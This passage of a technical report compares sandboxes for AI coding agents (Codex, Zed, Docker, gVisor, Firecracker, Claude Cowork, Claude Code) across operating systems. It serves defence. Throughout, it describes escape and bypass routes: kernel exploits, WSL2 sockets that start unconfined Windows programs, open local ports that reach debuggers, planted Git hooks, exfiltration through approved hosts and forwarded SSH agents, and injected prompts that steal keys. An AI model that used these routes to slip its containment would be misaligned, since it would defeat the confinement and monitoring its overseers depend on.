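Wiesen's first working design combined two older parts of Windows, security identifiers (SIDs) and access control lists (ACLs). A SID identifies a user, a group or a login session. Each file and folder has an ACL, which records the access each SID has to it. A program can also create a SID that belongs to no real user, and Codex creates one called `sandbox-write`.

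Every Windows process also carries a token, which records its identity and privileges. Codex starts the agent's commands with a write-restricted token. Windows then allows a write only if the token's user has permission and at least one SID on a separate list inside the token does too. Codex puts three SIDs on that list: `sandbox-write`, the current login session, and `Everyone`, the group that includes all users.

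During setup, Codex changes the ACL of the project folder so that `sandbox-write` may write there. It also denies that SID write access to three subfolders, among them `.git`. For a developer whose project is in `C:\work\shop`, the checks work out as follows:

| Action | Check on the user | Check on the listed SIDs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a source file in the project | Passes | Passes through `sandbox-write` | Allowed |
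| Change a file in the user's Documents folder | Passes | Fails | Blocked |
| Change a file in the project's `.git` folder | Passes | Fails because of the explicit denial | Blocked |
| Change a file in a folder open to all users | Passes | Passes through `Everyone` | Allowed |
| Read a private key in the user's profile | Passes | Windows makes no second check | Allowed |

The fourth row shows that the write clause depends on permissions set long before Codex was installed. A shared folder that everyone may change remains writable from inside the sandbox, so two Windows machines with the same version of Codex can differ in where commands can write. According to *Windows*, a page in OpenAI's Codex documentation, the program warns about such folders and asks the user to correct their permissions.

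A Seatbelt profile lasts only as long as the process it confines, so a harness can write a different one for the next command. On Windows, much of the policy is stored on disk, in the ACLs of the developer's folders. Wiesen reports that applying these ACLs can take a long time in some projects and that changing the policy later is slow and complex. The stored rules may also no longer match the machine's current state. OpenAI lists moving a project and changing permissions among the reasons a working sandbox may stop working.

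### Network limits and the elevated sandbox

The first design, now called the unelevated sandbox, had no firewall rules, so its network limits were only advisory. Codex set environment variables that directed web traffic to a dead address, made Git's network commands fail, and placed dummy versions of the SSH tools ahead of the real ones. A developer who ran a package installer would see it fail and could then approve network access.

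Wiesen judged these limits too weak to keep as the main design, partly because many legitimate programs never read the proxy settings. Zed uses proxy settings on macOS as well, but there the kernel blocks programs that ignore them.

Windows Firewall had no suitable way to single out the agent's commands, so administrator rights alone would not have solved the problem. The firewall can't match a rule to the extra SIDs in a restricted token. A rule for `python.exe` would also block the developer's own Python programs, and a rule for the developer's account would block everything the developer runs. OpenAI therefore needed a separate account for the agent's commands.

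The elevated sandbox creates two local Windows accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account. Commands with network permission run under the online account, which the rule doesn't cover. This setup either blocks network access or leaves it open, so approving individual hosts requires another mechanism, such as a proxy.

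Launching a command also became more complicated. Codex runs as the developer, and Windows would not reliably let it start a process with another account's restricted token. Codex now

1. starts a small helper program under one of the sandbox accounts;
2. has the helper create a write-restricted token for that account;
3. has the helper start the agent's command with the new token.

The two designs compare as follows:

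| | Unelevated sandbox | Elevated sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Account that runs commands | The developer's own | A separate local account |
| Writes | Restricted token and ACLs | Restricted token and ACLs |
| Network | Settings that a program can ignore | Firewall rule for the offline account |
| Reads | Whatever the developer can read | Whatever the account's ACLs permit |
| Setup | No administrator rights | Administrator approval |

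The separate account could have helped with the credential clause, since a Windows user normally can't read another user's profile folder. But Codex allows broad read access by default, so its setup program grants the sandbox accounts read access to the developer's profile and to common system folders. The program works through this list of folders in the background, and Wiesen calls the list best-effort. If it misses a folder, commands can't read that folder until the user adds it, which is inconvenient but doesn't weaken protection. A harness with a stricter policy could use the same accounts without giving them access to the developer's credentials.

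Both designs also put commands on a private desktop by default. Windows programs that share a desktop can interact with one another's windows, a problem similar to the one Apple Events create on a Mac. Users can turn the private desktop off for compatibility with older behaviour.

### When Codex uses the weaker design

Codex switches to the unelevated sandbox when it can't finish setting up the elevated one. OpenAI says this commonly happens when the user declines the administrator prompt, when company policy prevents programs from creating local accounts or changing the firewall, or when Windows blocks the type of login that the accounts created during setup need to run commands.

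After the switch to the fallback, the restricted token and the ACLs still limit writes, but the user loses the separate account and the firewall rule. The fallback protects almost as well as the elevated sandbox against an agent that mistakenly deletes files outside the project. But if injected instructions tell the agent to send the project's source code to an outside server, only the elevated sandbox has a rule that blocks the connection even if the program doesn't cooperate.

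Companies are especially likely to run into the causes that OpenAI lists. Strictly managed laptops often block new accounts and firewall changes for good reasons, but these restrictions leave Codex with its weaker network protection. A developer with full control of a home computer may get the stronger protection after one click. OpenAI recommends Windows 11 and supports fully updated Windows 10 machines less reliably, but it notes that some managed devices block the setup even when their version of Windows is suitable.

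OpenAI advises companies to work with their IT team to get the elevated mode working. An administrator still has to find out which mode each machine uses, because Codex on Windows runs in a sandbox in both modes but meets the reference policy's network clause in only one.

### Microsoft's isolation features for agents

While OpenAI was building its own sandbox, Microsoft began adding features to Windows to confine agents. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) described separate standard accounts for agents and an "agent workspace", in which an agent gets its own desktop and sees little of the user's. These features were experimental and off by default.

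In June 2026, Microsoft released a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, the toolkit that translates one policy for different systems. On Windows, it offers two main forms of isolation. Process isolation restricts a command's file and network access within the user's own session. GitHub adopted it early for its Copilot command-line agent. Session isolation runs the agent under a different account with its own session, so that it can't reach the user's desktop, clipboard or input devices. Windows records the agent's actions under that account, so an administrator can tell them from the user's. Microsoft also planned an option based on microVMs for riskier work.

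Process isolation relies partly on AppContainer, which OpenAI had rejected for Codex. Origin, which published a tour of MXC's source code, found AppContainer capabilities among the mechanisms that enforce MXC's policies. MXC partly addresses Wiesen's objection with a function that finds the developer's installed tools and adds their folders to the list of readable ones. The harness can then build a list of permissions at run time, but it still has to predict what an open-ended task will need.

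Microsoft warned that some of the June preview's generated policies were too permissive and that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". A developer could write one configuration file for all three systems, but some of its fields were supported on only some of them. On Windows, a policy could not list forbidden paths or filter network traffic by host. On macOS, it could not send traffic through a proxy, and support for Seatbelt was still experimental.

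MXC on Windows did not support forbidden paths, so the credential clause was as awkward to express there as it is with Landlock. A policy that allowed the whole home folder except `.ssh` would work on Linux, where MXC uses bubblewrap by default, but not on Windows.

Microsoft made MXC generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes the policy as outside the agent's control, so that generated code can't grant itself more access. General availability means that Microsoft considers MXC ready for production, unlike the June version. Some of the gaps from June may remain, so anyone who relies on a particular rule should check it against the installed version.

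MXC also supports fewer versions of Windows than Codex's own sandbox. The preview's process isolation needed Windows 11 version 24H2 or later, and session isolation needed a test build from the Windows Insider programme. Codex's native sandbox can work on Windows 10 version 1809 or later. A company may therefore have to keep using a vendor's own sandbox on its older machines after moving its newer ones to MXC.

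Millward (2026), in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, lists Codex and GitHub Copilot among the agents that support MXC and expects Claude Code to follow. That would matter because Claude Code has had no sandbox on native Windows. Two products that support MXC can still differ greatly in what they confine because, according to the announcement, a developer can use it for generated code, plugins, individual tools, the harness or the entire agent.

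Millward reports that, as of October, Microsoft planned to let administrators manage MXC containers "soon" through Intune, its service for managing company devices. Until administrators can require a given form of isolation centrally, the choice is largely up to each agent's developer.

### WSL1 and WSL2

A harness can avoid most of these Windows mechanisms by running in the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL). WSL has two versions with different designs, and only the newer one can run bubblewrap.

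WSL1 runs Linux programs without a Linux kernel by translating their system calls into requests to the Windows kernel. It supports enough of the Linux interface for many command-line programs to work, but not the user namespaces that bubblewrap needs to build its sandbox. A user can install bubblewrap on WSL1, but it can't create the sandbox. OpenAI dropped support for WSL1 in version 0.115 of Codex, when it switched the Linux sandbox to bubblewrap.

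WSL2 runs an actual Linux kernel in a lightweight virtual machine, so bubblewrap works there much as it does on any Linux computer. Codex uses its Linux sandbox there instead of either Windows design. Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces, which stops bubblewrap on an ordinary installation of Ubuntu 24.04, doesn't affect Ubuntu in WSL, according to Zed. Ubuntu can therefore need an extra security profile for bubblewrap when installed directly on a computer, but not in WSL.

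WSL2's virtual machine does not by itself sandbox an agent. By default, Linux programs in WSL2 can access the Windows drive under `/mnt/c` with the Windows user's permissions. They can also start Windows programs, which Linux namespaces don't confine. Without bubblewrap or a similar tool, an agent in WSL2 could change most of the files it could change on Windows itself. A sandbox inside the virtual machine has to restrict both access to the mounted drive and the ability to start Windows programs.

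On Windows, Zed's sandbox relies entirely on WSL. If WSL is missing, Zed runs the agent's commands in a normal Windows shell, without the sandbox. This can change the shell too, so a command written for Linux may fail or behave differently.

### Zed's weaker guarantee on the Windows drive

Zed's sandbox has to ensure that the folder a command can change is the one the user approved. A path alone can't guarantee this, because the same path can refer to different files at different times. On Linux, Zed opens the approved file or folder and keeps a reference to the underlying object, called an inode, so the reference stays correct even if somebody changes what the path refers to.

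This method gives less certainty for files on the Windows drive. WSL presents them to Linux through something like a network drive, so the Linux inode represents a separate file that Windows manages. Zed can hold the inode, but this does not guarantee that the inode will keep referring to the same Windows file while the sandbox is running. If it came to refer to a different file, a command might write outside the folders that the user approved.

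Zed reports that its own tests did not produce an escape. The connection was stable, and when Zed tried the usual way of swapping one folder for another, the inode number changed, so the sandbox's check would detect the swap and refuse it. But Zed found no documented guarantee of this behaviour for every version and configuration of Windows and WSL. It therefore believes that the weakness is hard to exploit but does not rule it out.

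This conclusion is strict because Zed designed the sandbox to withstand a determined attacker who controls the project's files, not just an agent that makes mistakes. Zed's failed attempts to escape the sandbox are fairly good evidence that it would contain an agent's mistakes, since an agent that errs by accident isn't searching for rare conditions, but they are much weaker evidence that it would stop such an attacker.

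The weakness applies whenever the user grants write access to something on the Windows drive, including the project itself. A project in WSL's own Linux file system gets the full guarantee. OpenAI also advises Codex users to keep their code there, but for faster file access and fewer problems with links and permissions. A Codex user could easily read that as a performance tip and ignore it on a fast machine. Zed warns users when a sandbox includes files on the Windows drive, so they learn of the weaker guarantee when it applies to them.

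Zed's network controls are less flexible in WSL than on macOS and ordinary Linux, where the user can approve a single host and a proxy enforces the choice. In WSL, Zed rejects requests for individual hosts, so an agent that needs one package server has to request access to the whole internet. Zed's developers don't explain the restriction. Linux supports per-host access elsewhere, so the reason may be the extra work of connecting a proxy to a sandbox inside WSL's virtual machine.

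Zed's WSL sandbox therefore can't enforce the reference policy's network clause once a task needs any outside host. The user must either keep the network closed, which makes the task fail, or open it completely. Zed at least makes the agent request the broader access explicitly. If it silently turned a request for one host into access to all hosts, the user would wrongly believe the agent could reach only that host.

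## gVisor and microVMs: what a separate kernel changes and what it still needs from the host

With shared-kernel isolation, a bug in the host's kernel can let a hostile command escape the sandbox. gVisor and microVMs reduce this risk by giving commands a different kernel to call, but they need more from the host than most shared-kernel sandboxes do.

### One file write in three designs

Suppose an agent's command changes `cart.py`, a file in a project folder that the user has shared with the sandbox.

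In an ordinary container, the command makes one system call to the host's kernel to open the file and another to write to it. The container's seccomp filter allows both calls, its mount namespace determines which file the path refers to, and the kernel checks the permissions and makes the change. An attacker has to defeat only this kernel, and can use any system call the filter allows to do so. gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes a program in this position as "only one system call away from host compromise".

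gVisor is an open-source program that takes over the kernel's role for the programs inside it. There, the same write takes four steps:

1. The command asks to open the file, and gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel carries it out.
2. The Sentry, the part of gVisor that answers system calls, handles the request in its own code. It can't open files on the host, so it asks a helper process called the Gofer.
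3. The Gofer opens the file and gives the Sentry a file descriptor, a handle for that one file.
4. When the command writes, the Sentry receives that call as well and uses the handle to make its own write call to the host's kernel.

The host's kernel never directly carries out a call that the command makes. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit the Sentry and then attack the host's kernel using only the few calls that the Sentry may make. The two kernels share no code, so one bug is unlikely to defeat both. The Sentry is written in Go, which prevents most memory errors, a common source of kernel exploits. According to gVisor (2019), an attacker who took over the Gofer instead would get access to files but not to the host's network. The separation between the Sentry and the Gofer depends on configuration, though. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, an option called directfs lets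 the Sentry open files itself.

In a microVM, the command calls a complete guest kernel, usually Linux, which passes the change to a virtual device. Because `cart.py` is in a shared folder, the guest sends a request to a file server on the host, and that server changes the real file. If the file were on the virtual machine's own disk, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), a host program that imitates hardware, would write the data to a disk image instead.

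To escape a microVM, an attacker usually needs control of the guest's kernel first. This may be easy, since some products don't treat that kernel as a barrier. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that agents in its microVMs can use administrator rights because the hypervisor protects the host. The attacker then needs a flaw in the hypervisor or the VMM. A flaw in the VMM gives them only that program's permissions on the host, so they also have to defeat whatever confines it. But KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, is part of the host's kernel, and a serious flaw there could give them control of the whole machine.

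### gVisor's requirements

gVisor needs a Linux host, because it uses features of the Linux kernel to intercept calls and to confine itself. It can intercept calls in more than one way, and its developers call each way a platform. According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, the default since mid-2023 has been systrap, which uses seccomp to stop each call and hand control to the Sentry. Systrap doesn't need virtualization support, so it suits cloud servers that are themselves virtual machines. The KVM platform uses the processor's virtualization features and performs best on physical machines. It requires KVM and, as gVisor's *Changing Platforms* explains, permission to use the device file `/dev/kvm`.

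gVisor's developers want administrators to be able to switch between the two platforms without noticing a difference. But they acknowledge that the platforms differ in security, because each relies on different code in the host's kernel. Saying that an agent "runs in gVisor" therefore doesn't fully specify what protects the host.

gVisor leaves several jobs to the host. Linux control groups (cgroups) have to stop a command from using up the machine's memory or processor time, and the container's network rules have to restrict its connections. The host's kernel and firmware have to defend against side channels, in which a program infers secret data from the behaviour of shared hardware. Setting up gVisor's network also requires administrator rights, which gVisor gives up before any untrusted code runs.

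Someone who has installed gVisor can still fail to use it, or use it with a weak policy. Docker starts a container in gVisor only if the user selects it with `--runtime=runsc` or an administrator has made it the default. Otherwise, the same image starts in an ordinary container without an error. The `runsc do` command, intended for quick trials, gives the sandbox read access to the host's whole file system by default. The sandbox still has a separate kernel, but it does not satisfy the reference policy's credential clause.

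Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, its chat product, mainly to protect the company's systems and isolate customers from one another. The code runs on Anthropic's servers, in containers that last for one session. Anthropic can therefore choose the kernel, the platform and the settings, unlike the developer of a harness that runs on other people's laptops.

### Firecracker, its jailer and its host checklist

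Amazon released Firecracker, a virtual machine monitor (VMM), in November 2018. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), Amazon wanted Lambda, its service for running customers' code on demand, to combine the isolation of virtual machines with the quick startup of containers.

Firecracker runs only on Linux, and AWS says it needs KVM and read and write access to `/dev/kvm`. On a server that is already a virtual machine, this requires nested virtualization, which lets one virtual machine run others. Administrators may have good reasons to turn it off. iximiuz Labs disabled it after a series of serious vulnerabilities in KVM and the Linux kernel, according to a notice on its online lesson *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer*, which is unavailable until the site can safely turn nested virtualization back on.

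The jailer is a companion program that confines Firecracker itself. It places Firecracker in a cgroup, gives it a new file tree that contains little more than the devices it needs, and can move it into a separate network namespace. It then switches to an unprivileged user and starts Firecracker. An attacker who escapes the guest through a flaw in Firecracker is still in a restricted process.

Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* strongly advise using the jailer, with a different user for each microVM. They also advise turning off simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which runs two threads on one processor core, because data might leak from one virtual machine to another through the hardware they share. Manwaring's *Add back guidance to disable SMT* restored that advice. The advice on side channels like this one is written for machines on which several customers run arbitrary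 code. A developer running one agent on a workstation might reasonably skip some of it, but a company that hosts agents for many customers has much less reason to.

Products can use Firecracker without the jailer. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an agent sandbox whose first version does this, and lists it among the sandbox's limits. Crabbox, a tool that can start Firecracker machines, doesn't support the jailer either, and its readiness check fails if the user configures one. Both projects disclose this, but a buyer who hears only that a product "uses Firecracker" might assume it has the same second barrier as a well-run cloud service.

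### Containers inside virtual machines

Firecracker can't run directly on macOS or Windows, so products there use the system's built-in hypervisor. Apple's Virtualization framework lets a Mac app start a Linux virtual machine without extra system software. On Windows, an app can use the Host Compute Service (HCS), which manages virtual machines and containers on Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V. The host still needs a processor that supports virtualization, and Windows also needs the right optional features turned on.

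Many Mac and Windows users already run a virtual machine because Linux containers need a Linux kernel, which neither system can provide without virtualization. In Prasakis's comparison of agent sandboxes, three container-based products can be installed on a Mac but run only inside a Linux virtual machine from Docker Desktop, Colima or Podman.

Suppose a hostile program inside a container exploits a bug in the Linux kernel. If the developer is running the container with Docker Engine on a Linux workstation, the attacker now controls the workstation. If the developer is running the same container with Docker Desktop on a MacBook, the attacker controls Docker Desktop's virtual machine and needs another flaw to take over macOS.

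The MacBook's virtual machine protects macOS better than it protects the developer's files. All the developer's containers normally share that virtual machine, so an attacker who controls its kernel can reach all of them. Docker Desktop also gives the virtual machine access to users' home folders by default, so that containers can mount them. The attacker may then be able to read private keys that the original container couldn't see.

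The difference also depends on the product, since Docker Desktop uses a virtual machine on Linux too. To find out which kernel a container shares, an administrator has to check how Docker was installed as well as which operating system the computer runs.

### What Docker Sandboxes provides on each system

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Its first version used containers and mounted the host's Docker socket, the connection through which programs control Docker. Docker now warns that mounting this socket in a container would give an agent full access to the user's environment.

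Docker's *Migrating from legacy sandboxes* explains that Docker Desktop 4.58 replaced the containers with microVMs. Upgrading did not convert existing sandboxes, which stayed on the machine as ordinary containers but no longer appeared in the product's list. In February 2026, Docker's documentation listed microVM support only for macOS and, experimentally, Windows, and referred Linux users to the old containers in version 4.57. A company using Docker Sandboxes for all its developers could therefore have had a separate kernel on its Macs but a shared one, with the Docker socket exposed, on its Linux machines.

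As of December 2026, a standalone program called `sbx` runs microVMs on all three systems. It uses Docker's own VMM instead of Firecracker, according to Docker, and a different hypervisor interface on each system:

| | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor interface | Hypervisor framework | Windows Hypervisor Platform | KVM |
| Supported hosts | macOS 14 or later on Apple silicon | Windows 11 on Intel or AMD | Ubuntu 24.04 or later on Intel, AMD or Arm |
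| Extra setup for local sandboxes | None listed | An administrator turns on the hypervisor platform | KVM is on, and the user belongs to the `kvm` group |
| Isolation in February 2026 | MicroVM | MicroVM (experimental) | Container |

According to Docker's installation guide, local sandboxes on Linux don't start without KVM. For the reference policy, this is safer than falling back to containers, but a developer whose company server lacks nested virtualization can't use a local sandbox there.

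A Docker microVM's network restrictions also depend on its version. The older version, which Docker has deprecated, allowed all outgoing traffic by default except to private networks and the user's own machine. With `sbx`, all outgoing TCP traffic goes through a proxy on the host, which allows a connection only if a rule matches, and UDP is off by default.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

The office workers who use Claude Cowork often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic ran the first version entirely inside a virtual machine instead of relying on approval prompts. It used Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and HCS on Windows.

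The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, file system and list of processes. On the host, it can access only the user's chosen workspace folder and the `.claude` folder. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a token with limited rights for each session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's login.

Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms. Two work outside the guest kernel and would still hold if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine. The other four depend on the guest, and Anthropic kept them minimal because the outer two provide most of the isolation. When assessing a similar product, it matters where each control runs, because an agent with administrator rights in the guest may be able to switch off the controls that run there.

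Anthropic's fix for the Cowork file leak described earlier shows why some controls still belong inside the virtual machine. Anthropic added a proxy there that passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry that machine's own session token. The proxy is inside the machine because the servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from others. It blocks uploads to an attacker's account in an ordinary session, but it presumably offers less protection against an agent that has taken over the virtual machine.

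In the first version, the agent loop, the part of the harness that sends messages to the model and starts its commands, also ran in the virtual machine. No program outside could let a command run unconfined. But in Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead to a command running outside the sandbox.

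With this design, any failure during the virtual machine's startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the loop to the host so that Claude could still answer the user and help fix the problem. It considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That is fair for shell commands, but the loop now runs on the host and handles output from code that may be hostile, so a flaw in the loop could do more damage than before.

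The local MCP servers also moved from the virtual machine to the host, and this affects the containment claim more. In the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, could break when the virtual machine was updated, and couldn't work with databases and other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software users install, and administrators decide which ones to allow. A server on the host that can read the user's documents can pass them to the agent, even if the virtual machine has no access to their folder. The containment claim for Cowork is therefore accurate for the code that the agent executes, but not for every tool it can use.

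A separate kernel can also make an agent harder to monitor. Companies asked why their endpoint detection software, which monitors programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack, couldn't see what Cowork was doing. The software detects Cowork's virtual machine as a single hypervisor process and can't inspect the programs inside, because the isolation works in both directions. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. gVisor also keeps the programs inside it off the host's process list, though it offers its own monitoring feature. Under Seatbelt or bubblewrap, an agent's commands are ordinary processes on the host, so security software can monitor them as usual.

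### Shared folders, approved hosts and credentials

A separate kernel protects what the user hasn't shared with the agent. An agent needs some files, connections and credentials to be useful, and the boundary is designed to let these through.

By default, `sbx run` shares the current folder with the agent and lets it write there. Docker states that in this mode there is "no boundary" between the agent's edits and the host's files. The agent can change a build file or add a Git hook, a script that Git runs when the developer commits or pushes. If the developer later commits or builds the project outside the sandbox, the agent's code runs with the developer's permissions, even if the hypervisor has no flaw. If a project file also has a hard link (another name for the same file) in a different folder, the agent's edits change it there too.

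Users can limit what they share with the agent. In Docker's clone mode, the agent edits a private copy of the project, and the developer fetches the finished changes. The agent can still read the original folder, including `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. Tracekit Box leaves common credential files out of the agent's copy and returns the changes as a patch that can be accepted or rejected file by file. Cowork can share a folder in a mode that allows changes but not deletion, which helps prevent a careless agent from deleting the wrong files.

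A hypervisor cannot fix the limits of a list of approved hosts. Anthropic concluded from its file leak that approving a host gives the agent every function there, including uploads. Broad entries make this worse. Docker's default list includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides the AI ones that an agent may need, and Docker advises users to remove entries they don't use. Even Tracekit Box, whose virtual machine has no network card and reaches the outside only through programs on the host, does not check what the agent sends to an approved host. Ghosh gives the example of a service that downloads Go packages from other addresses on request, which an agent could use to pass data on.

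An AI agent can use credentials that it can't read. In Docker Sandboxes, a proxy on the host adds the API key to approved requests, so a hostile program in the virtual machine can't copy it. But Docker also forwards the user's SSH agent by default, a program that holds private keys and uses them on request. The keys never leave the host, yet any process in the sandbox can use them to log in to a server or sign data. With the right network access, a hijacked AI agent could change a company's code repository under the developer's name. The credential clause of the reference policy forbids reading key files, so this setup satisfies it, but much of the danger remains.

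### Whether separate kernels always rank higher

Many comparisons rank sandboxes by isolation primitive, with containers at the bottom and virtual machines at the top. Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation, but warns that any approach that allows network traffic can leak what the agent can read. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (2020) places containers, gVisor and Firecracker on a spectrum according to how much work they move out of the host's kernel. This spectrum describes where the code runs, but a design's safety also depends on the quality of that code and how much of it an attacker can reach.

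gVisor's developers dispute the ranking even for attacks on the kernel. They argue that the code that imitates hardware can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the VMM often runs on the host without a sandbox of its own. In their view, virtualization hardware alone doesn't make a system more secure. They have an interest in this argument, since gVisor can work without such hardware, but the same project also calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of workload isolation. The jailer exists because Firecracker's developers take the risk of a flawed VMM seriously too.

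Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs but says the comparison with Seatbelt depends on the threat model, and leaves it to a separate study. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, but that kernel also enforces a detailed policy on the agent. The paper distinguishes two boundaries. A separate kernel strengthens the one that protects the host from the sandbox, while the one that controls traffic between the sandbox and other machines depends almost entirely on the network rules.

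Suppose one developer uses a Seatbelt profile that enforces the reference policy, and another uses a microVM with the whole home folder shared and the network open. If the agent has an exploit for the host's kernel, the microVM probably protects better. If the agent follows injected instructions to send the developer's SSH keys to an outside server, Seatbelt blocks both the read and the connection, while the microVM allows both. Neither sandbox stops the agent from deleting the project by mistake.

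The second threat, where the agent misuses access it already has, is the one Anthropic has met in practice. It reports that the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor in its products have been dependable, but that its own network proxy failed. This is one company's experience, and attackers who can escape a hypervisor may not have targeted its products. Still, it suggests that someone already using a microVM may gain more from limiting the shared folders and approved hosts than from looking for a stronger hypervisor.

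A well-configured microVM usually protects the host better than a shared kernel when both give the agent the same files, connections and credentials, because exploiting a bug in the guest kernel is not enough to reach the host. A company that relies on live endpoint monitoring may still prefer a shared kernel if it worries more about missing an attack in progress than about a kernel exploit.

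## The same agent on different systems: what product documentation shows

Most developers install a coding agent, copy a settings file from a colleague and get whatever protection the product can provide with those settings on their machine. They never choose between Seatbelt, bubblewrap and a microVM themselves. Claude Code is a useful example of how much this protection varies between systems, because Anthropic documents the agent's behaviour on each one in detail.

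### One settings file on four machines

Suppose a company writes the reference policy into a Claude Code settings file. The file turns on the sandbox (off by default), approves one package registry, and hides `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials` from commands. Four developers install it, one each on a Mac, a Linux laptop, WSL2 and native Windows.

On the Mac, the sandbox starts with no further setup. On Linux and WSL2, it needs bubblewrap and socat, a program that relays traffic between the sandbox and the proxy. If either package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, as it does on native Windows. Developers can type `/sandbox` to open a panel that lists missing packages.

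The table compares the four machines with the required packages installed. It is based on Anthropic's documentation, which covers versions up to 2.1.285.

| | macOS | Linux | WSL2 | Native Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes outside the project | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Hosts not on the list | Need approval | Need approval | Need approval | Allowed |
| A masked credential file | Unreadable | Shows a placeholder | Shows a placeholder | Readable |
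| Servers on the developer's own machine | Blocked, but one setting opens every port | Out of direct reach | Out of direct reach | Reachable |
| UNIX sockets | Blocked by default | Blocked only with an optional filter | Blocked only with an optional filter | Unrestricted |
| Git over SSH to an approved host | Fails | Works | Works | Works |

In the last column, "allowed" means that no sandbox stops the command, although Claude Code may still ask the user before running it.

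Some of these differences make a task fail on one system but work on another, and developers may loosen the policy to get it working. For example, `git push` over SSH works on Linux and in WSL2 once the user has approved the host, because Claude Code sends Git's SSH connection through its proxy. On macOS, the same command fails because the connection can't authenticate to the proxy. Anthropic suggests switching to HTTPS. Developers who have to keep SSH can exempt Git's network commands from the sandbox, but those commands can then reach any host. A Mac user may end up with a weaker network limit than a Linux user who started from the same policy file.

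Credential masking creates similar pressure. On Linux and in WSL2, GitHub's `gh` tool can log in with a masked copy of its settings file. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the whole file, so `gh` can't log in. That protects the token, but it gives the developer a reason to exempt `gh` from the sandbox. Anthropic already suggests the same exemption on macOS when `gh` fails to verify certificates. An exempted `gh` runs with the developer's full access and the real token. Masking applies only to sandboxed commands, so it has no effect on native Windows.

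A developer who asks the agent to test a website often has a server running on the same machine. By default, sandboxed commands can't connect to it directly. On macOS, the setting `allowLocalBinding` lets them connect to every local port, including those of services that require no password. A command can then use such a service, for example a debugger, to act outside the sandbox. On Linux and in WSL2, the setting does nothing because each command has a private localhost. A Mac user who copies a settings file from a Linux developer could therefore open all local ports with a line that had no effect on the developer's machine.

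The filter for UNIX sockets, which Anthropic lists as optional, matters most in WSL2. On ordinary Linux, it stops commands from sending requests to programs such as Docker that run outside the sandbox. WSL2 also uses a UNIX socket to ask Windows to start a Windows program, so without the filter, a sandboxed command can start unconfined Windows programs. The sandbox still starts and still blocks ordinary writes and connections from Linux programs, so a quick test probably wouldn't reveal the gap. Anyone who relies on the reference policy in WSL2 needs the filter.

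### Tools that stay outside on every system

A better-protected host doesn't help contain the parts of Claude Code that run outside the shell sandbox. Besides the file tools, web tools and local MCP servers, these include hooks (commands that the user attaches to events in a session), language servers and the command that fills the status line. These helper processes all run with the developer's full access. When Claude opens apps and controls the screen, it uses the developer's real desktop.

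For the credential clause, a deny rule for Claude Code's Read tool is safer than a `denyRead` entry in the sandbox settings, because it can cover shell commands as well as the Read tool. On three of the four systems, Claude Code adds the rule to the sandbox configuration, and the operating system enforces it. On native Windows there is no sandbox configuration, so only Claude Code enforces the rule. It still stops the Read tool, but the operating system lets a shell command open the same file.

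Network rules also carry over from one tool to another. If a user allows the web tool to fetch pages from a site, Claude Code adds that site to the hosts that sandboxed commands may contact. The user may have meant only to let the agent read documentation there, but a shell command can also upload data to the site.

Cursor's *Run Modes* describes one way to reduce such mismatches. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, added a read setting called Workspace in version 3.23, released in October 2026. Under this setting, reading anything outside the project and a list of approved paths requires approval. The setting applies to the agent's own file reads and searches and, on macOS and Linux, to its sandboxed commands. It isn't the default, and it doesn't apply in Run Everything mode.

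### Forbidding writes to a file that does not exist yet

The project file `.mcp.json` lists the MCP servers for Claude Code to start. These servers run outside the sandbox, so a sandboxed command that could write to the file could cause a program to run outside the sandbox later. Claude Code therefore blocks writes to `.mcp.json`, even though commands may otherwise write to the folder where it belongs.

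Now suppose the project in `/Users/ana/shop` has no `.mcp.json`. On macOS, a Seatbelt rule can still protect the path:

```
(deny file-write* (literal "/Users/ana/shop/.mcp.json"))
```

Seatbelt checks the path at every write, including file creation, so the rule blocks creating `.mcp.json` as well as changing it later.

bubblewrap has no such rule to apply later. Before the command starts, it can mount an existing `.mcp.json` read-only on top of the writable project folder. If the file doesn't exist yet, there is nothing to cover. The protected path is then just an unused name in a writable folder, and the command can create a file there.

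On Linux and in WSL2, Claude Code solves this by putting an empty, read-only placeholder at the missing file's path while the command runs, then removing it. The command can't write to the placeholder, so the policy has the same effect for that path as on macOS.

The method has a side effect that Mac users don't see. If something kills the session before the cleanup, the placeholder stays behind. Each later session makes it read-only again at startup, which keeps the file protected but may prevent Claude Code from saving its own settings there. When that happens, a user's choice of "Yes, and don't ask again" doesn't last. The `claude doctor` command has warned about leftover placeholders since version 2.1.257.

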